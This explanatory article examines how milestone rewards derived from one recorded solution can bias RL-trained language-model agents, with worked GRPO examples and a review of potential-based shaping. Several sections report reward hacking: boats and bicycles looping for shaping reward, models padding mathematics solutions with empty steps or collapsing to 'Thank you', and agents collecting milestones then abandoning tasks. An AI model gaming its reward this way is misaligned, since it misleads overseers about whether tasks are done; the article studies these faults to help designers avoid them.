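# How Milestone Rewards Teach AI Agents One Annotated Route Instead of the Goal

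## Milestones, annotated routes and how runs are checked

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task. It reads a screen or a tool's reply, chooses an action, and repeats, often for dozens of steps. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. On long tasks, designers often add rewards for meeting intermediate conditions, called milestones, which they often take from a single recorded solution. That solution shows only one way to do the task, so an agent rewarded for completing its stages may learn that way instead of the task.

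### Why successes are rare on long tasks

A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions in one attempt at a task. An outcome check tests whether the goal has been met at the end of the run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a run by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the database contains a reservation, regardless of what the agent wrote.

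*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, makes an old argument for rewarding only the outcome. It says that reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces while losing the game.

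But outcome reward only works if some runs succeed. Widely used algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) run the agent several times on the same task and shift the model towards the runs that scored better than the rest of the group. If every run fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted tasks on which the agent already succeeds 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 runs.

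Success rates fall below that floor quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each necessary stage right nine times in ten, it will finish a ten-stage task in about 35% of runs, a fifty-stage task in about 0.5%, and a hundred-stage task in about 0.003%.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) model a solution as *n* points that the agent must reach. It reaches each one with probability *p* once it has the prerequisites, so a whole run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise has a mean of *p*ⁿ and, when success is rare, a standard deviation of roughly the square root of *p*ⁿ, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the updates shrinks like *p*^(*n*/2). If the reward is instead the fraction of points reached, the ratio shrinks only like 1/√*n*, under some regularity conditions. At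 *p* = 0.9, going from 50 points to 100 divides the ratio by about 14 with outcome reward and by about 1.4 with partial credit. In one simulated task, a single success took over 12 million samples.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, looked for the same problem in an actual agent. They used GRPO to train a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The trained agent solved 76.7% of the tasks that take at most four steps and 53.5% of those that take more than seven. Throughout training, 39–47% of runs completed at least one milestone but failed the task and earned zero, the same as a run that achieved nothing. Wang and colleagues count every failed run, over 73% of the sample, as giving no learning signal, which seems too strong. When a group contains a success, the algorithm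 does learn from the failures, by making every action in them less likely, including sound early steps. Consistent with this, at the peak, over 40% of the actions they compared across runs at identical states got credit in one run and blame in another.

### What milestones add, and where they come from

Milestones give a failed run credit for the part it got right. When Wang and colleagues divided runs at milestones and assigned credit to each segment, success on the long ALFWorld tasks rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent that builds machine-learning models reached medal standard on 27.3% of tasks after training with milestone reward, against 13.6% after training with a reward only for correct format and top-tier performance. The percentages fit a test set of 22 tasks, which would mean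 six medals against three, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The milestones were output in the right format, code that runs, and successively higher levels of performance, so any good method of building the model would pass them all.

Many tasks have no such performance levels, so someone has to write the milestones. A convenient source is the annotated route, a recorded solution, usually a human demonstration, from which a designer derives checks or rewards. Fu and colleagues take their points from one reference solution per task. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, start from one successful run by the agent itself and have a language model condense it into a list of milestones such as "Search button clicked". When the agent later finds a better way, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling, the language model revises the list. On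 AndroidWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, their larger agent solved 44.0% after this training, compared with 39.7% after training with outcome reward and 32.8% before training. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, also use no human annotation. They look for candidate milestones in the agent's successful runs and for recurring traps in its failed ones.

### Moving a meeting

Suppose the task is to move a meeting to Thursday at 15:00 and tell the attendees. A person records a solution in which they open the calendar app, open the event's page, change the time, save it, open the mail app and write to the attendees. A designer takes three milestones from the recording: calendar app opened, event page opened and mail app opened. These seem reasonable, since software can easily detect each one and a person doing the task by hand would probably reach all three.

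Now suppose an agent issues one scripted calendar command that changes the time and sends the notices. The meeting is now on Thursday at 15:00 and everybody knows, but the run has passed none of the three milestones.

That run is a valid alternative, meaning one that reaches the goal within the task's rules but departs from the annotated route. If the user's employer forbids scripted access to calendars, the command breaks the rules and the run is not a valid alternative. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a run stays within the rules. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The test recorded a failure, although the solution was better for the customer.

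The table sets the annotated route beside the calendar command and beside a run that opens all three things and then stops.

| Condition | Annotated route | Calendar command | Opens everything, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar app opened | yes | no | yes |
| Event page opened | yes | no | yes |
| Mail app opened | yes | no | yes |
| Event set for Thursday 15:00 | yes | yes | no |
| Attendees notified | yes | yes | no |

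An outcome check for this task would test the last two rows. *WorkBench* (Styles and colleagues, 2024) tests office work this way. The agent works in a sandbox of five databases, and the grader compares their contents after the run with what a correct run should leave. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the sandbox includes 300 calendar events and 500 emails, and there are 690 tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* also corrects errors in the original scoring and expected answers, so an outcome check can be wrong too. In *WorkBench*, each task must have one unambiguous end state. The meeting task would need some care to meet this requirement, because an automatic calendar notice and an email written by the agent would be worded differently, and a strict comparison would accept only one of them.

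### Actions, states and order

An action-based check compares what the agent did with a recorded action or tool call, such as tapping the calendar icon. A state-based check tests a fact about the environment, such as a database entry showing that an event starts on Thursday at 15:00, regardless of how it came about. Designers can combine the two. Anthropic's guide sketches a grader for a customer-refund task that checks both state (whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed) and actions (whether the agent called the tools for verifying identity, issuing the refund and sending a confirmation).

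Action-based checks can reject correct runs when the recording holds only one route. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*, which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, that datasets typically supply a single reference path because annotators cannot list every way of doing a task. Anthropic reports the same problem with tests that require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

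Checking states only partly solves the problem, because a state-based milestone can still be route-specific, meaning that at least one valid route does not pass it. In the meeting example, "mail app opened" is a fact about the state of the device, and a program can verify it without looking at any taps, however the agent opened the app. But the calendar command is a valid alternative that never opens the mail app, so this milestone is route-specific. "Attendees notified" is also a fact about state, but it is not route-specific, because telling the attendees is part of the task and a run that skips it has not reached the goal.

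Wang and colleagues define milestones as observable state changes, which can easily include both sorts. In ALFWorld, one milestone is that an object has finished heating, which no run can avoid if the chore is to heat that object. In WebShop, a simulated online store, a milestone is a page transition that advances towards the target product, but another way of searching the store may lead through other pages.

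An action-based check does not penalize alternative routes when only one action in the environment can achieve the result. If the refund tool is the only way to issue a refund, checking that the agent called it successfully is nearly the same as checking that the refund was issued.

Milestones can be order-sensitive, counting only in a set sequence, or order-invariant, counting in any sequence. Zheng and colleagues use order-sensitive milestones. A pointer marks the next milestone on the list, and an action earns milestone credit only if its description is similar enough to that entry. Fu and colleagues count how many reference points a run has reached so far, in any order.

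Suppose an agent opens the mail app first to see who is coming, then opens the calendar and the event page, changes the time, and has the calendar send the notices. With order-sensitive milestones it earns two out of three, because it opened the mail app before that milestone's turn. With order-invariant milestones it earns all three. The calendar command earns zero under both rules. Relaxing the order helps only runs that complete the annotated steps in a different sequence.

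### Three faults that need separate remedies

Milestones from an annotated route can leave valid alternatives with less reward. The calendar command gets no milestone credit, so training can make it rarer even though it worked, unless the reward for the outcome makes up the difference.

Milestone rewards can also give credit to an agent that does not finish. The run in the last column of the table has full milestone credit even though the meeting is still at its old time. Fu and colleagues point out that, because alternative routes also lose credit, a run that reaches many intermediate points and then fails may earn more than a run that reaches the goal by another path.

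A third fault can go unnoticed in runs that succeed. An agent that has often been rewarded for opening the mail app may keep opening it at the end of every calendar task, even when nobody needs to be notified. If the calendar has already sent the notices, the agent emails everyone again. The meeting has still been moved, the attendees know, and all three milestones are met. The agent has copied the step without learning its purpose, and the reward doesn't distinguish it from an agent that has learned it.

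Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. If a designer gives milestone credit only to runs that reach the goal, a run that stops early gets nothing, but a run that uses the calendar command still scores lower than one that follows the annotated route. If the designer replaces "mail app opened" with "event set for Thursday 15:00", every valid route passes the new milestone, but a run that changes the time without telling anyone still gets credit for it.

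### When a check becomes a reward

The same code often scores a benchmark and computes a training reward. Barber and Denain describe training and benchmarking as two uses of one product, which consists of a task, its grader and its surroundings. An employee at one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company with a commercial interest in such products, said in a talk published by AI Engineer that training environments are "essentially the same thing as evals".

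A grading error has a different effect in each use. On a benchmark, it produces a wrong score, which a person can discover by reading the runs. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive set-up, the same model scored 95%.

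During training, if the check wrongly rejects the calendar command, the agent becomes less likely to use it each time a run that tried it scores lower than other runs in its group. After enough updates, the agent may stop trying the command, and the logs will then contain no rejections to reveal the error.

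## Why a successful run by another route can be scored below average

The simplest way to combine milestones with an outcome check is to add them up. A run earns 1 if it reaches the goal, plus a weight *w* for each milestone it passes:

reward = (1 if the run succeeds, otherwise 0) + *w* × (number of milestones passed)

Published milestone rewards use different weights. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long computing tasks with a reward of 1 for success plus 0.25 times a progress score between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues add a milestone term to their smartphone agent's outcome reward and reduce that term's weight as training goes on.

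With *w* = 0.2 and the three milestones of the meeting example, a run that follows the annotated route and moves the meeting earns 1.6. A run that uses the calendar command also moves the meeting but earns 1.0. The run that opens everything and then stops earns 0.6. Every success still scores higher than every failure, so the weight looks cautious.

### When the more reliable route loses

Training raises the agent's average reward, so the comparison that matters is between the averages of the two routes. Suppose the annotated route A succeeds with probability *p* and passes *m* milestones on average, while the alternative B succeeds with probability *q* and passes *n*. Their average rewards are *p* + *wm* and *q* + *wn*. B earns more only if

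*q* − *p* > *w* × (*m* − *n*)

B's success rate must exceed A's by more than the weight times the difference in milestones passed. A milestone that both routes always pass cancels out of that difference, so only route-specific milestones put B at a disadvantage.

Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and passes all three milestones whether or not it succeeds. It earns an average of 1.2, with 0.6 from successes and 0.6 from milestones. B succeeds 90% of the time but passes no milestones, so it earns 0.9. The reward therefore favours A even though B succeeds more often. Even a route that always succeeded would earn less than A if it skipped the three milestones, because its reward would be only 1.0.

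Such an alternative cannot outscore A on average if A's success rate plus the forgone milestone credit is 1 or more. With 0.6 of credit, that happens once A succeeds 40% of the time, so the better the agent gets at the annotated route, the harder it is for any other route to compete. A smaller weight would help. In this example, B would win with *w* below 0.1, and a perfect alternative would win with *w* below about 0.13. But to choose such a weight deliberately, the designer would need to know both routes' success rates, and often nobody has thought of the alternative.

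The example slightly overstates A's average reward, because failed runs often stop early. If A's failed runs pass only one milestone each, A averages 2.2 milestones and a reward of 1.04, which an alternative can't match even if it always succeeds. If they pass none, A's average reward is 0.96, and an alternative needs a success rate above 96% to beat it. When A is the more reliable of the two routes, the milestones don't distort the choice, since outcome reward would favour A anyway.

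### A group of four runs

GRPO never computes these averages directly. It gives each run in a group a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (run's reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that every token (word or piece of a word) the model wrote in a run gets the same advantage. *TAPO* (2026) describes the same rule for agents, in which the algorithm sums a run's step rewards and gives every action the advantage of the whole run.

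Suppose an agent tries the meeting task four times. Two runs follow the annotated route and succeed, one succeeds with the calendar command, and one passes all three milestones but fails the task. With milestone rewards, the mean reward is 1.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.42.

| Run | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with milestones | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated route, success | 1 | +0.58 | 1.6 | +0.94 |
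| Annotated route, success | 1 | +0.58 | 1.6 | +0.94 |
| Calendar command, success | 1 | +0.58 | 1.0 | −0.47 |
| Annotated route, failure | 0 | −1.73 | 0.6 | −1.41 |

The calendar command did everything the user asked, and the update makes it rarer. (Some software computes the standard deviation with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which gives −0.41 and +0.50 for this run, with the same signs.)

The effect is clearest at the first action, where the routes diverge. Three of the four runs open the calendar app, and their advantages sum to +0.47 with milestones and −0.58 with outcome reward alone. The fourth run issues the command, and its advantage is −0.47 with milestones and +0.58 with outcome reward alone. Training on the same four runs therefore favors opening the app with milestones and issuing the command with outcome reward alone.

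A successful run falls below the group mean whenever

*w* × (group's mean number of milestones − the run's own number) > group's failure rate

In the table, the left side is 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45, which is above the failure rate of 0.25. The failure rate drops as the agent improves, so late in training a small shortfall in milestones is enough to put a successful run's score below average.

If the fourth run had succeeded too, the rewards would be 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.0. The alternative would score −1.73, the same as the only failure did under outcome reward. Outcome reward would give all four runs a score of zero, since they all succeeded. A smaller weight would not help. With *w* = 0.002, the differences between the rewards are much smaller, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the alternative still scores −1.73. A weight low enough to protect an alternative in the averages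 can therefore still fail to protect it in a group where every run succeeds.

### When no run succeeds

The case for milestones rests on groups in which every run fails. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, a group of *G* runs contains no success with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ. Hu and colleagues calculate that with eight runs per group, 66% of groups contain no success at *p* = 5%, and 92% at *p* = 1%. With sixteen runs, 44% still contain none at *p* = 5%. They also ran a model, before and after training, eight times on each of 12 versions of a task in which the agent must rebuild a retail database from corrupted files. None of the 192 runs passed, so outcome reward gave no signal in any of the 24 groups, but their progress score varied within every group.

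In the meeting task, suppose four runs fail after passing three, two, one and no milestones. With milestones, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 instead of all being zero.

The agent may still learn to avoid the alternative. A run that issues the calendar command with the wrong date needs only the right date to succeed, but it has passed no milestones, so it gets the −1.34. Early in training, when successes are rarest and milestones are most useful, an alternative can therefore become less likely before it has ever succeeded.

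The progress term had a small benefit in *Tev*. Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with and without the term, then tested it on 18 others. Its mean score was 0.25 before training, 0.25 after training without the term, and 0.29 after training with it. Over five attempts per task, the model fully solved two of the 18 tasks (11%) with the term and one (6%) without it.

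The benefit of the extra signal also depends on what it measures. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, asked agents to predict their next observation and rewarded improvements in accuracy. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, success earned a reward of 10, while predictions could add at most 0.1 over a whole run. Even so, all eleven runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed, except in a synthetic environment, where training stalled. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Success there ended at 1% or lower with each prediction weight Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1). When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of training without the prediction reward.

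These experiments show that a reward term can have a large effect despite a low weight, though they don't show that milestone rewards make agents collapse, because prediction accuracy is not a milestone. When every run in a group fails, the small term is the only thing that varies, and the division magnifies it to full size. Hu and colleagues accept this for their own reward, arguing that it is safe because their score measures exact progress towards a known correct result. That defence doesn't apply to milestones from a single recording, which measure progress along that recording.

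### Extra reward that cancels out

There is a way to pay for intermediate progress without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell worked it out in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

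Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding *F* does not change which policies (the agent's rules for choosing actions) are best. The converse also holds. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, no other extra reward for moves between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment, apart from one that only rescales the original reward.

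A poor potential may slow the agent's learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes potentials from a model that reads images, points out that this guarantee holds even if the potential is incorrect or changes during training.

The idea of the proof is to add up the extra rewards over a run. Without discounting, they are

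(Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + (Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, with discounting, the shaping rewards over a run of *T* steps sum to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). The agent cannot affect the starting state. If it cannot affect the end term either, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and cannot change how the policies rank.

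Discounting shrinks the end term to nothing in a task that goes on forever, but most agent tasks end. Grześ showed in 2017 that the guarantee can then fail if runs end in states with different potentials. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run can end, including where it runs out of time. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this restores the original returns.

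Milestones add a second condition, because the potential must be a function of the state. "Mail app opened" describes a past event, and once the agent has closed the app, the screen may look just as it did before. A potential that counts the milestones passed so far therefore needs a state that records them. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on the history of states visited, which is one way to keep such a record.

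Both conditions are easy to meet in the meeting task. Let the potential be 0.2 times the number of milestones passed so far, and zero at the end of the run. Without discounting, the annotated route gains 0.2 three times and loses 0.6 when the run ends. The calendar command gains and loses nothing. Both runs score 1 in total, and the run that opens everything and then stops scores 0. The averages for routes A and B become 0.6 and 0.9, so the more reliable route, B, now has the higher average.

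An ordinary milestone bonus leaves out the final deduction. Awarding each bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but it doesn't make the bonuses cancel out. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that the one-time bonuses in its own reward functions can still change which runs score higher.

### Why whole-run scoring gains nothing from it

The final deduction keeps the calendar command from being penalized, but it also removes the help that milestones were meant to give. When GRPO scores whole runs, it uses only each run's total, and shaping with a zero end potential changes every total by the same amount. The advantages in the table therefore revert to those of outcome reward, with +0.58 for the alternative. In a group where every run fails, the advantages are all zero.

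This is why Hu and colleagues do not set their end potential to zero. They note that a zero end potential would again give every run in a failed group the same reward. A designer who scores whole runs must therefore choose between shaping that has no effect and a milestone reward that has an effect but no guarantee.

Shaping can help a learner that assigns credit before the run is over. Tabular Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action in each state and revises its estimates after every step. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping such a learner is equivalent to starting its estimates at Φ instead of zero. The potentials direct its early exploration, and experience gradually corrects the estimates. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so the potentials have nothing to initialize.

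Splitting a run into steps is not enough if the method credits each action with all the reward from that point to the end of the run, as some methods do. If the end potential is zero and there is no discounting, the shaping rewards from state *s* onwards sum to −Φ(*s*), whichever action the agent took in *s*. They may reduce noise when the algorithm compares actions taken in different states, but they don't show which action in *s* was better. For that, the method has to judge an action by the next step or the next few.

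Cancellation over a run also does not protect an agent if the algorithm rescales the steps separately. Wang's prediction reward, too, consisted of differences between successive scores. But the algorithm divided by the spread of the individual step rewards, and in failed groups those rewards stayed large relative to everything else even though their sum over a run was tiny. The shaping theorem did not cover this reward anyway, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions as well as on the environment.

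Step-by-step credit can also take more compute than it is worth. Singh and colleagues split a model's solutions to mathematics problems into segments and credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer, which is a difference of potentials. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after equal numbers of updates. But estimating those chances required sampling fresh continuations, which made up 91% of all the text generated. The method finished 14.3 points behind with equal amounts of generated text and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. Because the problem was the compute needed to estimate the potential, the result doesn't count against milestones that a program can check with almost no compute, such as whether an event starts at 15:00.

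### Shaping in recent language-model agents

Most recent work on language-model agents uses the idea of potential differences without meeting the theorem's conditions, and several papers acknowledge this.

*Tev* meets the condition on states, because its potential is a score of the files in the agent's workspace. It fails the condition on endings, but Hu and colleagues work out how much damage that can do. Their score equals 1 exactly when a strict checker accepts the workspace, so every successful run gets full progress credit and only failed runs can differ. If λ is the weight on progress and *p* the success rate of the less successful policy, that policy can earn more only if it trails by less than

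λ(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + λ)

With their weight of 0.25, this is at most 20 percentage points, and 8 points when *p* is 60%. It also requires the weaker policy's failed runs to be nearly complete and the other policy's to have achieved almost nothing. If the same total weight were spread over milestones that a successful alternative skips, the alternative would need a lead of more than 25 points at any success rate. *Tev* avoids this because it gives the same reward to any two runs that leave the same files, however they produced them.

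*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) needs no recorded solution. It gives each screen or text observation a potential equal to the average return of the runs in the group that passed through it. An action gets extra credit for leading to an observation with a higher potential. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed run it opened the cabinet, and in another it went to the cabinet when it was already there. Outcome reward penalized both actions equally, whereas *PGPO* gave more credit to opening the cabinet. Because the potentials come from outcomes, a successful alternative route also raises the potential of the observations along it.

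The method uses these differences directly as advantages, with no claim of invariance. The potentials also don't help when every run in a group fails, which is when help is most needed. All the returns are then zero (leaving aside penalties for invalid actions), and so are all the potentials. The formula gives the potential term its largest weight in this case, but the weight has no effect because it multiplies zero.

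*MileGPO*, which finds its milestones in the agent's own successful runs, discards negative changes in potential. It rewards moves towards a milestone and penalizes moves towards a trap, but never takes back the credit when the agent moves away again. The terms therefore do not cancel, and Qian and colleagues call the method a one-sided credit rule, distinct from policy-invariant shaping. They do guard against the scaling problem by normalizing the rewards with and without the milestone correction separately, then weighting the difference between the two, so the division in the normalization cannot cancel the weight.

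In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a web-browsing agent with milestone rewards. Their state includes every earlier action, which is enough to record the milestones passed. They state that their method gives up the strict conditions of the shaping theorem in exchange for signals that are easier to learn from. Success on the web tasks of WebArena-Lite rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but this reflects the whole training procedure and does not isolate the effect of the milestones. They also claim that treating milestones as auxiliary rewards guarantees no bias against the real goal, but this does not follow from the theorem once its conditions are dropped.

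*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which trains language models to reason, makes a stronger claim, presenting a theorem that its shaping preserves the best policy. It uses GRPO on whole responses, and the extra reward for each response is the bonus assigned to the finished text. That bonus is the end potential, and it differs between responses, so the condition that Grześ identified is not met. If the result holds, it needs a justification other than the cancellation.

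The guarantee fits more naturally where the learner estimates the values of actions. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's feedback as the potential for such a learner. It contrasts this with earlier systems in which a language model writes the reward function directly, so a mistake in it can change the best policy. If the potential meets the conditions, a mistake in it could slow learning but would not make the wrong route the best one.

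## Collecting milestones without finishing the task

In the meeting example, milestones can make an agent favour the wrong route, but the agent still gains by finishing. That changes if the agent can earn the same milestone repeatedly, or if finishing would lose more reward than it is likely to earn. If a task has enough milestones, a run that fails can outscore one that succeeds.

### Earning the same milestone repeatedly

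Suppose the "mail app opened" milestone gives a reward of 0.2 every time the agent opens the app. An agent that follows the annotated route earns 1.6. An agent that opens and closes the app nine times earns 1.8 without using the calendar, and a longer time limit would let it earn more.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early example. An agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. It earned reward for moving towards the target but received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer. An equal penalty for moving away would have reduced the net reward for a full lap to zero. Potential-based shaping relies on this cancellation.

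OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and OpenAI had assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the loop to a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed which policy was best.

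OpenAI suggested several remedies, including human demonstrations and human feedback, but did not report retraining the boat with any of them. Rewarding each target only once would end the loop, because the boat could then collect only three rewards in the lagoon. But if the last target came before the finish line, this change would not make the boat cross the line.

Another approach is to reward the agent more for having finished than for continuing. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the agent earns a reward at every step while it rides along the trail, and a larger one at every step while it stands in the final zone. Each attempt has a fixed length, so arriving earlier always earns more total reward before discounting. The discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 500 steps away to less than 1% of its value, so a separate reward for exploring guides the agent when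 it is far from the goal.

### Padding solutions in mathematics

Language models can also collect rewards for steps of reasoning without solving the problem. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a solution. If training adds up the scores, every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for individual steps as well as correct answers. A correct answer was worth 5 and each step at most 1. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, which scored 146.42 in total, a step consisting of the word "nothing" scored 0.13. At that score, 39 such steps earn more than a correct answer. The model's accuracy on the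 MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. With the summed step scores added, it was 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

Gao and colleagues tested a flat penalty per step and an adjustment for length on artificially padded solutions, and neither reliably removed the incentive. Two rules that limit the total reward worked better. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lower the total but never raise it. The other gives each step its own score minus the next step's, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow. With both rules, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on correct answers alone, so limiting the total prevented the damage but the step scores added little.

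In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of padding in a 7-billion-parameter model. Planning steps scored well and mistaken solution steps scored badly, so summing the scores taught the model to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

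Their fix scores a solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores, so adding more good steps doesn't raise the total. Training with this rule and no checks on final answers raised the average to 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on checked answers alone. Combining the rule with checked answers on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3, which is 5 points better than checked answers alone. But 4.5 of those points came from a single test, AMC23, so the advantage may not be general.

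Even the improved rule eventually failed when step scores were the only reward. At update 270, the step reward kept rising while correctness fell sharply, and the model began to answer with "Thank you" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. Two surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), list padding among the known ways models exploit such rewards.

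These step scores came from a fallible model, whereas a program can check many milestones and reward each only once, which rules out simple padding. But reward and success can still diverge in a similar way in agents, as they did with the prediction reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

The worst-step rule would also be a poor choice for route-specific milestones. If a milestone scores 1 when a run passes it and 0 otherwise, the minimum is 1 only for runs that pass every milestone, so a valid alternative route that skips one would get no milestone credit.

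### When finishing costs more than it pays

Some rewards subtract a small amount for every step to keep runs short. Suppose the penalty in the meeting task is 0.02 per step. The agent needs 10 steps to collect the three milestones and 20 more to finish, and it completes those last 20 steps 30% of the time.

| Behaviour | Milestones | Expected success reward | Step costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
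| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collects milestones, then stops | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Collects milestones, then tries to finish | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The agent does best to stop after the last milestone. By then it keeps its 0.6 whatever it does next, and trying to finish subtracts 0.4 from its reward for an expected gain of 0.3. Changing the weight on the milestones doesn't affect that last decision. The milestones make the first ten steps worthwhile, because without them the agent would do best not to start.

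Trying to finish would earn more reward on average than stopping early if the agent succeeded more than 40% of the time. But an agent that stops early gets no practice at the final steps, so it may never reach that success rate. Discounting alone doesn't cause this problem, because a delayed reward is still worth more than nothing.

The designer can raise the success reward above 1.33 or cut the step penalty below 0.015. Adding a milestone in the last stretch, such as "event set for Thursday 15:00", also gives the agent more reason to continue. Withholding all milestone credit until the run succeeds is less useful. Success would then be worth 1.6, so an agent past the last milestone would continue, because its expected reward of 0.48 exceeds the remaining penalties of 0.4. But the penalties for the whole run total 0.6, so the agent would do better not to start.

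When steps cost real money, giving up can be sensible. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o seemed good at abandoning tasks that were beyond it in *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Llama 3.1 405B took more steps and cost nearly twice as much, but completed fewer tasks. Penalizing each step can teach an agent when to give up, but milestone credit complicates this by rewarding the agent for starting tasks it is going to abandon.

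### When a failed run outscores a success

Now suppose a longer task has ten milestones worth 0.2 each, and success is worth 1. A failed run that passes all ten earns 2.0. A run that succeeds by another route and passes four earns 1.8. No milestone has paid twice and steps cost nothing. A failed run comes out ahead whenever

*w* × (milestones passed by the failed run − milestones passed by the success) > 1

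With *w* = 0.2, a gap of six is enough.

Finishing the task still adds 1 to the reward of a run that has passed all ten milestones. But when the agent can finish only by a route other than the annotated one, the reward favours the annotated route anyway. The agent averages 2.0 if it passes all ten milestones on that route and then always fails, compared with 1.8 if it always succeeds by the other route.

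The same thing can happen within a GRPO group. Suppose the other two runs fail after three milestones and earn 0.6 each. The failure with ten milestones then gets an advantage of +1.15 and the success gets +0.84, so training reinforces the failure more strongly than the success. With outcome reward alone, the success would get +1.73 and the three failures −0.58 each.

### Testing the remedies

The table applies several rules to the failed run, the alternative that succeeds with four milestones, and a run that completes the annotated route.

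| Reward rule | Failure, ten milestones | Success, four milestones | Success, ten milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Each milestone pays once | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Milestone credit stops at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
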